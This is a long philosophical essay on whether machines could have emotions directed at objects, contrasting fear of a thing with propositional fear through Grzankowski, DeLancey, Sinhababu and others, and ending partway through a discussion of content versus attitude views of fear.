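# Whether machines can have emotions that are about something, and what fear of an object would be in a machine

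## What has to be judged, and the ideas needed to judge it

Most emotions are about something. People fear dogs, resent insults and grieve for the dead. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and they disagree over what gives an emotion this property and whether every emotion has it. Engineers can build robots that detect hazards and back away from them, and language models write fluently about being afraid. The philosophers' disagreement bears on these machines because whether any of them has, or could have, a fear about something depends on what such a fear is.

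### Three states at one gate

Suppose three postmen are on their rounds. The first sees a large dog behind a gate and is simply afraid of it. The second sees a similar dog and is afraid that it will bite him. The third meets no dog, but he has felt uneasy since he woke up and cannot say what is wrong. All three might have a quick pulse and a quick step, and look much the same from across the street, but they differ in what their fear or unease is about, if it is about anything.

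Fear, in the ordinary sense, is an episode with several parts that tend to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) lists these parts for a hiker who meets a grizzly bear: an appraisal of the bear as dangerous, a faster heartbeat, an unpleasant feeling, a typical facial expression, a tendency to flee and a narrowing of attention. Theorists disagree about which parts are essential to an emotion, and much of the argument about machines is the same disagreement. The word "fear" can also refer to a disposition. Tappolet (2025) points out in *Foundations of Emotion* that a woman who "fears dogs" may not be feeling fear now, but is disposed to feel it when a dog is near. Anyone who claims that a machine fears something should therefore say whether they mean an episode or a disposition, since evidence of the disposition need not show that an episode is occurring.

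One part of the postman's episode of fear is the feeling, or what it is like for him to be afraid. William James argued in 1884 that the feeling is the whole emotion, and that it is our awareness of our own bodily changes. The standard objection, which Tappolet sets out, is that James's theory leaves out the dog, which is what the postman's fear is about. A bare feeling is about nothing, and a feeling of a pounding heart is about the heart.

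The uneasy man is in a mood, as most people draw the line. Moods resemble emotions, especially in their bodily effects and in how they incline a person to act, but they seem to lack a particular object. Some philosophers think they still have an object of a broader kind. Peter Goldie thought that a mood takes the whole world as its object, and Carolyn Price thinks that it has a generic object and monitors for particular ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for such views, which is that if a mood is about nothing, it is hard to see how it could be fitting or unfitting. A robot that lowered all its alarm thresholds at once would look more like the uneasy man than like the man who fears the dog.

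### What a fear can be about

The target of an emotion is the particular thing it is directed at, such as the dog in the postman's fear. Targets can be imaginary, as when people fear ghosts. A target can also differ from the emotion's cause. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* describes a drunk man who gets annoyed at a companion over something trivial. Drink may well be the cause of his annoyance, but he is annoyed at his companion, not at the drink. Likewise, an engineer who knows exactly what causes an internal state in a machine does not yet know what the state is about.

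Being afraid of the dog, rather than amused or disgusted by it, means taking it to be dangerous. In 1963 Anthony Kenny revived the medieval idea of a formal object, the property that an emotion implicitly ascribes to its target (whatever the emotion is about) and that makes an emotion of that type fitting. The formal object of fear is danger, that of sadness is loss, and that of anger is a slight. A fear can be mistaken because its target may not fit this formal object. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an animal blocking the path that turns out to be a shih tzu.

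Danger is a better candidate for the formal object of fear than "being scary". Prinz argues in *Gut Reactions* (2004) that if fear represented whatever scares the person who has it, no fear could ever be mistaken. Fear of danger can be mistaken, because things can scare people without being dangerous, and can be dangerous without scaring anyone, as radiation was before people knew about it. But Prinz adds that danger is always danger to some creature. It is easy enough to say what is dangerous to a person, but for a machine someone has to explain what could be dangerous to it, and it is not obvious that anything could.

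When a man is afraid that the dog will bite him, the words after "that" form a whole sentence, which can be true or false. Philosophers call this kind of state a propositional attitude, and belief is the standard example. Grzankowski (2013), in *Non-Propositional Attitudes*, offers an exact test. Roughly, an attitude such as believing, hoping or fearing is propositional just in case, for anyone who holds it towards a proposition, the truth of that proposition would always make the world the way the person believes, hopes or fears it to be. Fearing that the dog will bite passes, because if the dog does bite, things are as the man feared. The test can't be applied to fearing the dog, because a dog cannot be true.

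Grzankowski would class the plain fear of the dog with Indiana Jones's fear of snakes. Each is an objectual attitude, which means it is about its object, but not by way of a proposition about that object. An attitude is objectual because of how it relates a person to its object, whatever that object is. A sufficiently confused person could fear a proposition in the way other people fear dogs, and that fear would still be objectual.

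Philosophers dispute whether fears can be purely objectual, or whether everyone who is afraid of a dog is really afraid that it will do something and just leaves that part unsaid. Brown (2005), reviewing Craig DeLancey's *Passionate Engines*, reports DeLancey's view that a person can simply be afraid of a snake, and that assuming a further thought, such as "that it may bite me", goes beyond the evidence.

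### Representing and misrepresenting

A mental state's intentional content is what the state is about and how the state presents it, such as a particular dog presented as dangerous. Grzankowski uses "content" more narrowly, for whatever makes a state true, accurate or satisfied, and so denies that objectual attitudes have content. In the wider sense, they can have content even if nothing in them is true or false.

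A state with content represents something. On Papineau's demanding account in *Teleosemantics*, any representation portrays the world as being a certain way, and so divides the possibilities into those that make it true and those that do not. He counts fears as representations, along with beliefs, perceptions, maps and sentences. The fear that the dog will bite fits this account easily, but plain fear of the dog is harder to fit. It can divide the possibilities if the danger is part of what it represents, since the dog either is dangerous or isn't. If the fear represents only the dog, and the danger comes in some other way, it is much less clear what would make the fear true.

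Many philosophers treat the capacity to be wrong as the mark of a real representation. Smoke on a hillside is a good sign of fire, but Prinz, following the philosopher Fred Dretske, denies that it represents fire, because there is no such thing as mistaken smoke. Where lava and dry ice also give off smoke, smoke indicates fire or lava or dry ice. But if a wolf at dusk triggers a person's concept of a dog, the person has made an error. On Dretske's view, the difference is one of function. The person acquired the concept in order to respond to dogs, so when it responds to a wolf, it does not do what it is for. Theories that ground content in function in ways like this are called teleosemantics.

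The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes the question of what makes a state represent anything at all from the question of what makes it represent one thing rather than another. These questions are easy to confuse. Someone might grant that a robot's collision sensor represents something and still doubt that it represents danger, because it might represent only that a surface is near.

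### Why machines make the question hard

According to judgment theories of emotion, which Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum defended in different forms, to be afraid of a dog is to judge that it is dangerous. If every emotion is a judgment or requires one, a machine needs beliefs before it can have fears, so anyone arguing that machines can have emotions must first show that they can have beliefs. Vaidya (2024) takes this approach in *Can machines have emotions?*, arguing that machines with artificial general intelligence could have emotions because they could make the judgments that constitute emotions such as anger. He also denies that any particular feeling or bodily profile is essential to anger.

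That argument depends on the judgment theory, which has trouble accounting for some fears. Mice get frightened, as Tappolet notes, but it is far from clear that they have the concept of danger, which they would seem to need in order to judge something dangerous. A person can also stand on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon, judge it perfectly safe and still be afraid of it. Nussbaum replies by broadening "judgment" to include a wordless acceptance of how the world seems, which a mouse could manage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a pyrrhic victory because, if the word is stretched far enough, the theory becomes trivially true and no longer explains what emotions are.

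Suppose some emotions do not require beliefs. To have one, a mouse may need only what psychologists call an affect program, a fast and largely automatic package of detection, bodily change and readiness to act. A fairly simple machine might have something similar, and we would not first have to settle whether it believes anything.

Fear in a machine must take more than the ability to represent something, because even a smoke detector seems to have that ability. Prinz (2003), in *Emotion, Psychosemantics, and Embodied Appraisals*, uses the detector as one illustration of how to get "meaning on the cheap". Its makers set it up to respond to smoke from fires, so if a match struck underneath makes it beep, the beep is an error. The beep can stand for something like "smoke from fire here now" even though it has no meaningful parts. Prinz uses the example to show that a simple state can carry a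 complex content, and he does not suggest that the detector has emotions. But it does seem to represent, and to misrepresent, without having any beliefs.

The alarm has no target, because nothing in it picks out the toaster as the culprit. It has only one response, and nothing is at stake for it if the house burns down. Its function comes from its designers' intentions, which are already about something, so a theory of where aboutness comes from cannot rely on them. It presumably feels nothing. Any of these might be why the alarm does not fear anything, and the answer affects which other machines could. A robot that tracks one particular dog and keeps away from it has a target and a flexible response, but its function also comes from designers. Anyone who counts the robot as afraid needs to explain why an alarm with a camera and wheels would not count too. Anyone who adopts a stricter standard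 to exclude the alarm should check that it does not also exclude the mouse.

### Content and conscious feeling

Many people would name feeling first as an ingredient of emotion. Tappolet lists as an open question whether artificial systems could have emotions even if they cannot experience anything. This question can be split in two. The first part is whether a machine could be in a state that is directed at a thing and in some way concerns the danger it poses, which is a matter of content. The second is whether there would be anything it is like for the machine to be in that state, which is a matter of consciousness. The subject here is content. Researchers can learn something about it by studying what a state responds to, what it is for and what it does, whereas there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine.

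People often settle the content question by accident while arguing about something else. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes two extremes. Some hold that a system that produces apt emotional language has emotion in every sense that matters in practice. Others identify emotion with felt experience, so no evidence about a machine's structure or behaviour could establish it. Neither camp has any reason to ask what the machine's state is about. Positions between these extremes are possible. For example, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes that the AI company Anthropic reported "functional emotions" in its model Claude without claiming that Claude feels anything.

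Some philosophers would object to separating what an emotion is about from how it feels. Goldie held that the feeling in an emotion is already directed at the world. For him, a walker's fear of slipping is a feeling towards the ice as dangerous, and a description of what the fear is about is incomplete if it leaves out the feeling. If he is right, a machine with the content but not the feeling has less than the postman has. Demian Whiting holds nearly the opposite view, that emotions are feelings without objects, and that the postman's fear is connected to the dog only through an accompanying thought. On this view, neither a machine nor a postman could have an emotion about a dog. Few theorists follow him, mostly because their own fears seem, on introspection, to be directed at things.

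### The questions in order

It is better to take the questions one at a time, because the answers constrain each other. If all fear is fear that something will happen, there is no need to explain how someone could fear a dog without fearing that something will happen. But anyone who thinks the postman can simply fear the dog still has to explain what danger has to do with his fear. It is also a mistake to skip ahead and conclude, for instance, that a machine is afraid of dogs because it has a state that tracks them.

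1. What kind of object does the fear have: a thing, such as the dog, or something that can be true or false, such as that the dog will bite?
2. What kind of state is it: a belief or judgment, or something that can occur without either?
3. What fixes its content, so that it concerns danger and not merely dark shapes or a racing heart?
4. Can a state of a machine meet those conditions, and would the machine need a body?
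5. If a machine's state does meet them, is it an emotion?

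## Fearing a thing and fearing that something will happen

Many philosophers assume propositionalism, the view that every attitude is at bottom an attitude to a proposition. The postman who is simply afraid of the dog is a problem for this view. Propositionalists agree that he is afraid of the dog, but they think this is only because he fears that it will bite him, believes that it is dangerous, or has some other attitude to a proposition. If they are right, a machine that can't represent anything as being the case can't be afraid of a dog, however well it tracks one.

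### Why propositions look necessary

There are good arguments for propositionalism. A postman who believes that the dog will bite him if he opens the gate, and who wants not to be bitten, leaves the gate shut. His belief and desire lead to this decision because their contents fit together logically, and a dog on its own has no logical relations to anything. Propositions also help when the feared thing does not exist. A child who fears the monster under her bed can't stand in any relation to the monster, since there isn't one, but she can believe or fear that a monster is there. Grzankowski's *Non-Propositional Attitudes* discusses a related argument from David Lewis. Someone who hears small feet around the house may expect a cat, but no particular cat. If what he expects has to be a thing, it must be a strange, incomplete cat. Propositionalism avoids this puzzle because, on that view, he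 expects that some cat or other is around.

Grzankowski, in *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional* (2015), separates two forms of the view. The stronger form is a reduction, on which "he fears the snake" just means something like "he fears that the snake will bite him". On the weaker form, the two sentences can differ in meaning, but the person fears the snake in virtue of having certain propositional attitudes. Grzankowski states this dependence as supervenience, which means that two people with exactly the same propositional attitudes must fear exactly the same things. The reduction entails the dependence, so an argument against the dependence counts against both forms.

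George Bealer developed a version of the dependence view in *Materialism and the Logical Structure of Intentionality* (1993). He holds that a proposition is about things even if nobody ever thinks of it. The proposition that Socrates is wise, for example, is about Socrates. On his view, mental states are about things because they relate people to propositions, or to other complex items that are already about things. Bealer calls an attitude to an object "mediated" if a person can have it only together with an attitude to a proposition, or another such item, about the same object. If someone sees a dog, it must seem to her that a dog is present, or that it is over there, or something similar. He doesn't specify the proposition, because it varies, and he challenges doubters to find a case where there is none. His examples are seeing things and looking for them, and he leaves open whether a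 person might be directly acquainted with something like a colour. Grzankowski reads him as extending the claim to fearing and liking.

Bealer's claim is weaker than supervenience. He holds that anyone related to an object in one of these ways must also have some propositional attitude, but not that the attitude is enough for the fear. He could accept that two people have all the same beliefs about a dog and only one of them is afraid of it.

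### Fear without the thought, and the thought without the fear

Suppose a visitor to a reptile house stands in front of a viper behind thick glass. She knows that it can't bite her, yet her heart is racing and she wants to leave. She is afraid of the snake but, as far as anyone can tell, not afraid that it will bite her. A propositionalist can insist that she must have this second fear somewhere in her mind, but the only evidence for it is the fear of the snake that it was supposed to explain.

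A person can also fear that something will happen without fearing the thing involved. Grzankowski imagines a man, Jones, who dislikes the prospect of a snake bite only because he doesn't want fang marks on his skin before a swimsuit competition. Jones fears that snakes will bite him, but he isn't afraid of snakes.

Other propositional attitudes also fail to capture what it is to fear snakes. If fearing snakes were believing that they are dangerous, every experienced snake charmer would fear them. Believing that snakes are scary to oneself is not enough either, because a bad therapist could talk Jones into that belief and he would still not react when he met one. Jones might also want to be far away from all snakes only because he thinks they tend to explode and explosions make him nervous. As Grzankowski says, Jones could meet all of these conditions at once and still not fear snakes.

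A propositionalist might say, more loosely, that to fear a thing is to fear that it has some property or other. This is much too broad. A woman who fears that her dog is ill is afraid for the dog, but she may not be afraid of it at all. Grzankowski's own example is about liking. Barack Obama could like that Osama bin Laden was dead without liking bin Laden. Restricting the property to something harmful that the thing might do to the person does not solve the problem. Jones before his competition shows that fearing such harm is not enough for fearing the thing, and the visitor at the glass shows that it is not necessary either.

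Even a reduction that fitted every case would get the object of the fear wrong. The postman fears the dog. If his fear were a fear that the dog will bite, its object would be that the dog will bite, not the dog itself. Grzankowski makes the same objection about liking. If John likes Sally, the object of his liking is Sally, but if he likes that Sally is pretty, it does not follow that he likes her.

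Grzankowski (2016), in *Limits of Propositionalism*, adds an argument from English. A man can fear that a disease will kill him without having any particular disease in mind. But if Bill fears a man, there must be a particular man he fears. A clause that begins with "that" seems always to allow the unspecific reading, so any translation of "Bill fears a man" into "Bill fears that a man will do such-and-such" adds a meaning the original lacks. Wanting is different, because Sally can want a boat without wanting any particular boat. This is one of Grzankowski's reasons for conceding that desires may all be propositional. He also admits that a propositionalist can avoid the argument by giving up on translation and claiming only that Bill's fear depends on some attitude about that particular man.

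Grzankowski therefore offers a further argument against dependence. A friend gets worked up around small, leashed and sometimes toothless dogs, and says each time that he fears they will harm him. Asked why, he answers, "I have a fear of dogs." This seems to be a real explanation, but if his fear of dogs consists in his fear that dogs will harm him, he has only repeated what he was asked to explain. A propositionalist could reply, though Grzankowski does not consider this, that a standing fear that dogs in general will do harm could explain today's fear that this terrier will, just as a general belief can explain a particular one. The example is more convincing if the friend has no general view about dogs and would agree, sitting at home, that nearly all of them are harmless.

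### The twins who agree about snakes

The case against supervenience begins with an experiment on great kiskadees, birds that eat small reptiles and share their range with a coral snake whose bite would probably kill them. In the 1977 experiment, which Grzankowski describes, S. M. Smith took six young kiskadees from their covered nests just after their eyes had opened, raised them in captivity, and showed them wooden dowels painted with rings or stripes in various colours. The birds gave intense alarm calls at dowels with the coral snake's red, yellow and black rings but not at the others, so they seem to have feared the snake before they had met one.

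Grzankowski then imagines creatures with richer minds. Adam and his twin Aaron come from a planet where snakes killed so many of their ancestors that everyone there is now born with a fear of snakes. Barry and his twin Benson come from a planet where snakes were never a threat. All four grow up in identical surroundings. They say sincerely that snakes aren't dangerous, and they would like to see one. Someone shows a snake to Aaron, who panics, and to Benson, who doesn't. Adam and Barry have never seen a snake. As far as anyone can tell, they believe, want and hope for all the same things, yet it seems that Adam fears snakes and Barry doesn't. If that is right, fear of snakes does not supervene on propositional attitudes.

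This case is consistent with Bealer's weaker requirement, because Adam has beliefs about snakes, including the belief that they are harmless. The young kiskadees are a harder case for Bealer. Before the first dowel appears, they presumably have no propositional attitudes about coral snakes, so if they already fear coral snakes, they do so without any such attitude. Bealer could reply that the birds do not yet have any attitude to snakes, only wiring that will produce one, and that when the dowel appears, it seems to them that something is there.

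That reply has some force, and it affects the case of the twins too. Adam's fear is a disposition, and Grzankowski grants that Aaron may acquire new propositional attitudes, such as a desire to get away, once a snake is in front of him. So the twins show at most that a standing fear need not depend on propositional attitudes. An episode of fear, like the postman's at the gate, might still always involve some. The visitor at the reptile house is better evidence about episodes, but she also has many propositional attitudes, and her case shows only that her fear does not consist in the obvious ones.

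### Why nearness matters

Neil Sinhababu thinks philosophers on Grzankowski's side have paid too much attention to how people talk. In *Advantages of Propositionalism* (2015), he asks which theory explains what people do. In his example, Jenny and Charles both desire the actor Johnny Depp, but Jenny wants to make love to him and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. If each simply has a desire for Depp, they have the same desire, and nobody could predict from it what either of them will do. Propositions distinguish the two desires, because Jenny desires that she make love to him and Charles desires that he eat him.

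He argues the same way about Adam. Adam's fright will increase as a snake gets closer, but not if the snake coils into the shape of a "d", the second letter of his name. A plain fear of snakes doesn't explain why only the first of these relations matters, so Sinhababu ascribes to Adam an innate propositional fear, perhaps a fear of being near snakes. In his view, "Adam fears snakes" is shorthand, and listeners fill in the missing relation from what they know about people and snakes. He admits he has no formula for filling it in.

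Grzankowski replies that Sinhababu wrongly treats plain fears as a replacement for propositional fears. Someone who believes in plain fears, such as a man's fear of Rover, can also believe in propositional fears, such as his fear that Rover has been harmed, and can appeal to them whenever an explanation needs one. Plain attitudes also explain some things themselves. For example, two people may both want to be far away from Jones, one because he fears Jones and the other because he only dislikes him.

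This deals with Jenny and Charles, particularly as Grzankowski gives up desire anyway. It deals less well with the approaching snake. If he credited Adam with a propositional fear of being near snakes, he would lose the example of the twins, whose propositional attitudes had to match. A better answer starts from a rough generalisation in Grzankowski's *A Relational Theory of Non-Propositional Attitudes*, that people who fear things tend to want to be away from them. If that tendency is part of what makes a state fear, Adam's fright should increase as the snake approaches, and his fear need not have any proposition about distance as its content.

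Sinhababu anticipates a move of this kind. He says that applying it to desire would require separate attitudes of wanting-to-eat, wanting-to-wear, wanting-to-own and so on, with no account of what they have in common, and he thinks the same goes for fear. This is a serious objection for desire, because people want to do such different things with chocolate and with necklaces. Fear is more uniform, though not perfectly so. It makes people keep away from dogs, snakes and muggers alike, but someone facing a gunman across a room may be more frightened when the gun swings towards him than when the gunman steps closer. A single rule that covers the snake and the gun would probably be that fright increases with apparent danger, and we would then have to settle whether danger is part of what the fear represents.

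Sinhababu also sets a low bar for having a propositional attitude. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued that most mammals can't have propositional desires, because they can't represent themselves or abstract relations such as causation. Sinhababu answers that whatever makes a dog try to eat its meat rather than mate with it helps to make the dog's desire a desire that it eat the meat. By that standard, a robot that backs away from dogs might well have a propositional fear of being near them, if its state counts as fear at all. Two people could agree about all of the robot's behavior and inner workings and still disagree about whether its state is propositional, because they disagree about how much structure a propositional state needs.

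### What a plain fear relates someone to

Grzankowski's positive account starts from a puzzle that Arthur Prior posed in 1971. If Sally exists, Jones's fear of her looks like a relation between him and her, but if she doesn't, there is nobody for him to be related to. Yet either way his fear seems to be the same sort of thing, and it would keep him out of the next room if he thought she was there.

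Grzankowski (2016), in *Attitudes Towards Objects*, solves the puzzle with representations, which can exist even when the things they are meant to represent do not. Fearing that Sally will come relates a person to a representation that works like a sentence, while fearing Sally relates them to one that works like a name. Sentences can be true or false, but names can only refer or fail to refer, so it makes no sense to ask when Jones's fear of Sally would be true. Jones fears Sally by having a representation of her and being disposed to use it in the way distinctive of fear, but he does not fear the representation itself.

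In *A Relational Theory of Non-Propositional Attitudes* the other end of the relation is a property. Sally's fear of Mary relates Sally to the property of being Mary, which could be true of Mary and of nobody else. Grzankowski thinks that there is likewise a property of being Pegasus, though nothing has it, so a fear of Pegasus can be a relation too. Propositions would be the wrong choice, since they would make the fear true or false. Concepts would nearly do, but he prefers properties because a chick might fear hawks without having the concept of a hawk. Spelled out, Sally fears Mary just in case Sally is in a state that

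- plays the part in her mental life that is distinctive of fear, and
- represents the very thing that the property of being Mary is, or would be, true of.

The obvious objection is that nobody fears a property. Sally is afraid of a person, and has probably never thought about the property of being that person. Grzankowski first replies that the name "Mary", after "fears", stands for the property of being Mary. By the same rule, the phrase "the property of being Mary", after "fears", stands for a different property, the property of being the property of being Mary. So "Sally fears Mary" does not entail "Sally fears the property of being Mary".

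He expects this to leave people unsatisfied, and it probably should, since it replaces one property with another when the complaint was about using properties at all. His second reply is better. On the standard theory of desire, someone who wants Mary to sing is related to the proposition that Mary sing, but nobody concludes that she wants a proposition. The proposition only specifies which desire she has, just as the property only specifies whom Sally's fear is about. Similarly, a nurse who records a temperature of 39 degrees relates her patient to a number only to specify how hot the patient is.

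The second reply succeeds, but it also shows how little the account requires of the property. The account leaves open which role makes a state a fear, and what makes the state represent Mary rather than someone else. It also doesn't restrict plain fear to living things. On this account, a robot would fear a particular dog if it had a state that played the role of fear and represented that dog. Whether any robot has such a state depends on how those two open questions are answered.

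### DeLancey's mixed view

DeLancey reached a similar position through the psychology of emotion. *Passionate Engines* (2002) adopts the affect program theory of basic emotions such as fear and anger. As Brown explains, DeLancey contrasts a student who is afraid that he will flunk an exam with someone who is afraid of a snake. Only a proposition can capture what the student fears, whereas the other person fears a material thing, which DeLancey calls a concretum. People also fear snakes that are absent or imaginary, so the fear has to involve a representation, but the single word "snake" is enough to describe it. Such a representation can't be true or false and can't serve as a premise in reasoning. DeLancey defines cognition as the processing of propositions, so he calls an emotion that involves only this simpler kind of representation "subcognitive".

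Brown writes that the representation "constitutes the intentional object" of the fear. Read strictly, this would mean that people fear their own representations, a mistake Grzankowski takes care to avoid. The philosopher George Graham, who also reviewed the book, describes a concretum as the represented thing itself, whether actual or imagined. His wording is safer because it means the person fears the snake.

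DeLancey does not hold that all fear is like this. Brown quotes him as saying that basic emotions "often have or are caused by propositional content", which the person need not believe. So on his view, fear is sometimes of a thing and sometimes of a state of affairs. The view that one type of emotion can take both kinds of object can be called "heterogeneous intentionality", though the phrase may not be DeLancey's own, since neither Brown nor Graham uses it in describing the book. Grzankowski also holds that fear can take both kinds of object. Trenton Merricks (2009) takes the opposite extreme from the propositionalists, arguing in *Propositional Attitudes?* that fear is never a propositional attitude, even when a "that" clause fully expresses what the person fears.

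Anyone who holds a mixed view has to explain why both states count as fear. The linguist and philosopher Jeffrey King noticed that it sounds wrong to join the two kinds of object under one verb, as in "he fears snakes and that the party will be a flop". "He ran a marathon and a company" sounds odd in a similar way because "ran" has two meanings there. King concludes that "fears" picks out two different relations. Grzankowski cites others who think fearing is a single kind of state that can have either an object or a propositional content. DeLancey can argue that if the snake and the exam set off the same affect program, the two episodes belong to one type, whatever the grammar of the verb. Whether they do is a question for psychology, and worrying about an exam a month away might have much less in common with recoiling from a snake than we would expect from the shared word.

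Brown disputes DeLancey's claim to have broken with cognitivism, the family of theories that make emotions a matter of cognition. He calls DeLancey's position "a dilute variant" of it, because DeLancey's subcognitive emotions still involve representations, are about things, and serve goals. For each of these features, Brown finds a prominent cognitivist who would accept it as enough for cognition. Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony, for example, hold that even a crude, fast representation of a snake is a representation, so the process is cognitive.

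This is a fair objection to the name "subcognitive", but it does little damage to the view, because DeLancey has said what he means by cognition. A reader who prefers the broader meaning can restate his claim as the claim that some fears represent a thing without involving any proposition about it. Brown's more serious worry is that a purely mechanical explanation of basic emotions might succeed without mentioning content. DeLancey's representations would then be unnecessary, and he would have attributed content to simple states that don't have it. He accuses other philosophers of the same mistake when they ascribe propositions to animals just to make sense of their behaviour. The worry is stronger for machines, because engineers can often describe their mechanisms completely. Anyone who says that a robot's avoidance state has a dog as its concretum should be able to say what that adds to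 a description of the robot's mechanism.

### Telling the two kinds of fear apart

If both kinds of fear exist, someone assessing an animal or a machine needs to know which kind, if either, it has. *Non-Propositional Attitudes* observes that someone who believes that grass is green attributes a property to grass, while someone who loves Sally or thinks of the number seven seems to refer to a thing without attributing anything to it. If a plain fear of a dog also attributes nothing to the dog, it should differ from the fear that the dog will bite with respect to truth, inference, negation and recombination.

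Whether a state can be true or false comes closest to a defining test, because Grzankowski himself uses it to identify propositional attitudes. An engineer could apply it to a robot by looking for an outcome that would show the robot was right. If the robot's software predicts a bite, checks whether one came, and corrects the prediction when it did not, then something in the robot can be true or false. If its avoidance state rises and falls with the presence of the dog, and no outcome would show it to be correct, the state is a better candidate for a plain fear of the dog.

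One problem with this mark is that a plain fear can still seem mistaken, as when the dog behind the gate turns out to be a shih tzu. Grzankowski denies that plain fears have even conditions of appropriateness. Anyone who thinks that fear of a harmless dog misrepresents it will say that a plain fear can be false, and will have to explain how the fear represents the dog as dangerous.

Inference is easier to misjudge. From the premises that the dog will bite him and that anyone it bites will need a doctor, the postman can conclude that he will need a doctor. Nothing follows from "the dog" alone, because it is not a premise. But fear of a thing can still combine with beliefs to produce sensible behaviour. A man who fears Bill and believes that Bill will be at the party stays at home. His fear supplies only a person to avoid, and his belief supplies the only proposition, though he may seem to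 be reasoning from the content of his fear. A test for a robot should therefore look for conclusions that follow from what it fears, such as preparations for a bite that would make no sense for a different kind of harm, because avoiding whichever room it has stored as the dog's location is not enough.

Negation has to apply to what is feared and not to the fearing, since anyone can fail to fear a dog. A shopkeeper who relies on a guard dog can fear that it is not in the yard tonight, but a burglar who simply fears the dog has no corresponding fear of "not the dog". A creature that fears only objects should therefore have trouble fearing an absence. Evidence of such a fear also has to be interpreted carefully, since an infant that cries when its mother leaves the room may be reacting to her absence without representing that she is absent.

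The proposition that the dog will bite the postman has parts that can be recombined. Someone who can fear this can also fear that the dog will bite the neighbour, or wonder whether the postman will bite the dog. A representation that works like a name has no parts to rearrange, although it can be used in different attitudes, as when one person fears the dog and another likes it.

Failing this last test proves less than passing it. The beep of Prinz's smoke detector passes the test of truth but has no parts to recombine. Sinhababu would count a dog's hunger as propositional on similar grounds. A simple state that can't be negated or recombined might therefore be a plain fear of a thing or a propositional state with no internal structure, and only the first mark distinguishes the two. Language models raise the opposite problem. A model can write that it fears the dog will bite, deny it, and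 swap the dog and the postman. This shows that its sentences have parts, but an internal state that influences those sentences may have none, so researchers have to test that state separately.

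## Where the danger comes in: what fear represents or how it represents

If the postman's fear of a harmless shih tzu is mistaken about the dog, it seems to represent the dog as dangerous. "The dog is dangerous" is a proposition, so even fear of an object would involve a proposition. Anyone who thinks the postman can fear the dog without a proposition, and still be mistaken, has to explain what part danger plays in the fear.

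### Danger in the content

On the content view, danger is part of what fear represents. Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, describes this as the dominant view among philosophers and takes care over what it claims. Let F stand for fearing, R for some other way of representing things, and angle brackets for a proposition. Three states then need to be kept apart:

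- The postman fears the dog: F(postman, dog).
- The postman represents the dog as dangerous: R(postman, ⟨dog, dangerous⟩).
- The postman fears that the dog is dangerous: F(postman, ⟨dog, dangerous⟩).

The content view explains the first state as an instance of the second, not the third, which someone could be in without being afraid of the dog. On this view, the postman still fears just the dog, and danger is part of the account of what fearing the dog consists in. The view therefore avoids the complaint that it gets the object of his fear wrong.

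Content theorists disagree about what R is. If R is judging, their view becomes the judgment theory, which has trouble explaining fear in mice. Most now prefer something closer to perception, as Tappolet (2016) does in *Emotion and Perception*. On this version, fear makes the dog's danger apparent to the postman in roughly the way sight makes its colour apparent, and he doesn't need a concept of danger.

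### Danger in the attitude

Deonna and Teroni, in *Emotions as Attitudes* (2015), think that this puts the danger in the wrong place. They compare fear with belief. A woman who believes that the gate is shut is right if and only if it is shut, but she can believe this without representing truth. A child can believe that grass is green before she has any idea of truth. There is also a threat of regress, as Grzankowski notes. If believing something meant believing that it is true, then believing that it is true would mean believing that it is true that it is true, and so on. Truth matters to belief because believing a proposition involves relying on it in reasoning, assenting to it when asked, and giving it up when the evidence goes against it.

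On the attitude view, danger matters to fear in the same way. The postman's fear represents the dog as he sees it, and danger comes in through the attitude of fearing. For Deonna and Teroni, to fear the dog is to feel one's body getting ready to forestall its impact, perhaps by running, freezing or striking first. This felt stance towards the dog is correct if and only if the dog is dangerous. Grzankowski compares this to kicking a ball gently, where the gentleness belongs to the kick and not to the ball.

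The attitude view also helps explain how fear could have both things and propositions as its objects. According to Deonna and Teroni, an emotion takes its content from the mental state it is based on. A man who sees an elephant approaching fears the elephant, while a man who hears that one is on its way fears that an elephant is about to arrive. Both are afraid because they have the same attitude. This would explain why DeLancey's examples of the snake and the exam are both cases of fear, but only if dreading an exam involves the same kind of bodily readiness as recoiling from a snake, which it may not.

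### Mitchell's weaker sense of "propositional"

A third option is to accept that fear of the dog has propositional content but deny that this makes it anything like a thought. Mitchell, in *Emotional Experience and Propositional Content*, defines a weak kind of propositional content. A state has it if the state is directed at an object under some aspect. Its content is then a whole state of affairs, which sets the conditions under which the state is correct. The frightened postman's experience presents the dog as dangerous, much as seeing a table presents it as brown. The brownness is part of what is seen, not a separate thought added afterwards, and Mitchell calls this passive predication. It requires some ability to pick out dangerous things as alike, but not a general concept of danger that could be used in any thought, so infants and animals are capable of it.

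Mitchell's claim is about episodes of emotion. He thinks it more plausible that standing dispositions are purely objectual, so the twin with an inborn fear of snakes is not a counterexample. He is also not persuaded by arguments from the grammar of sentences such as "Bill fears a man", because the structure of a report need not match the structure of the experience it reports.

Mitchell admits that one emotion without any such content would refute him, and the most promising candidate is love. Grzankowski has argued that it makes no sense to ask when John's love for Sally is accurate. Mitchell replies that people do say they were fools to love someone. He adds that if neither love nor hate presented Sally as being any particular way, Bill could make no sense of his own change from loving her to hating her. When people say they love someone and don't know why, Mitchell thinks the person seems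 lovable to them, but they can't tell which of her features make her seem so.

This is easier to accept for fear than for love. A man can be frightened of one particular dog without knowing what about it frightens him, and still agree he was wrong if the dog proves harmless. Few people would say a mother is wrong in the same way to love a son who turns out badly.

Mitchell's definition treats having propositional content as equivalent to having correctness conditions, but on the attitude view fear has correctness conditions even though it doesn't represent danger. He tries to accommodate this by allowing that the aspect might be something that merely bears on danger, such as an Alsatian's loud bark and sharp teeth. But if the experience presents only a loud dog with sharp teeth, it is accurate even when that dog is harmless, and fear of the dog is still misplaced. So either the danger is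 part of the aspect, which makes Mitchell's view a mild form of the content view, or something other than the content has to explain why the fear is incorrect.

### The harmless dog

On the content view, a postman's fear of a harmless dog is inaccurate in the same way as seeing a white wall as pink. On the attitude view, he may be seeing the dog exactly as it is, and his mistake is to take a fearful attitude towards it. The content view's explanation looks simpler, because being mistaken seems to be a matter of misrepresenting something.

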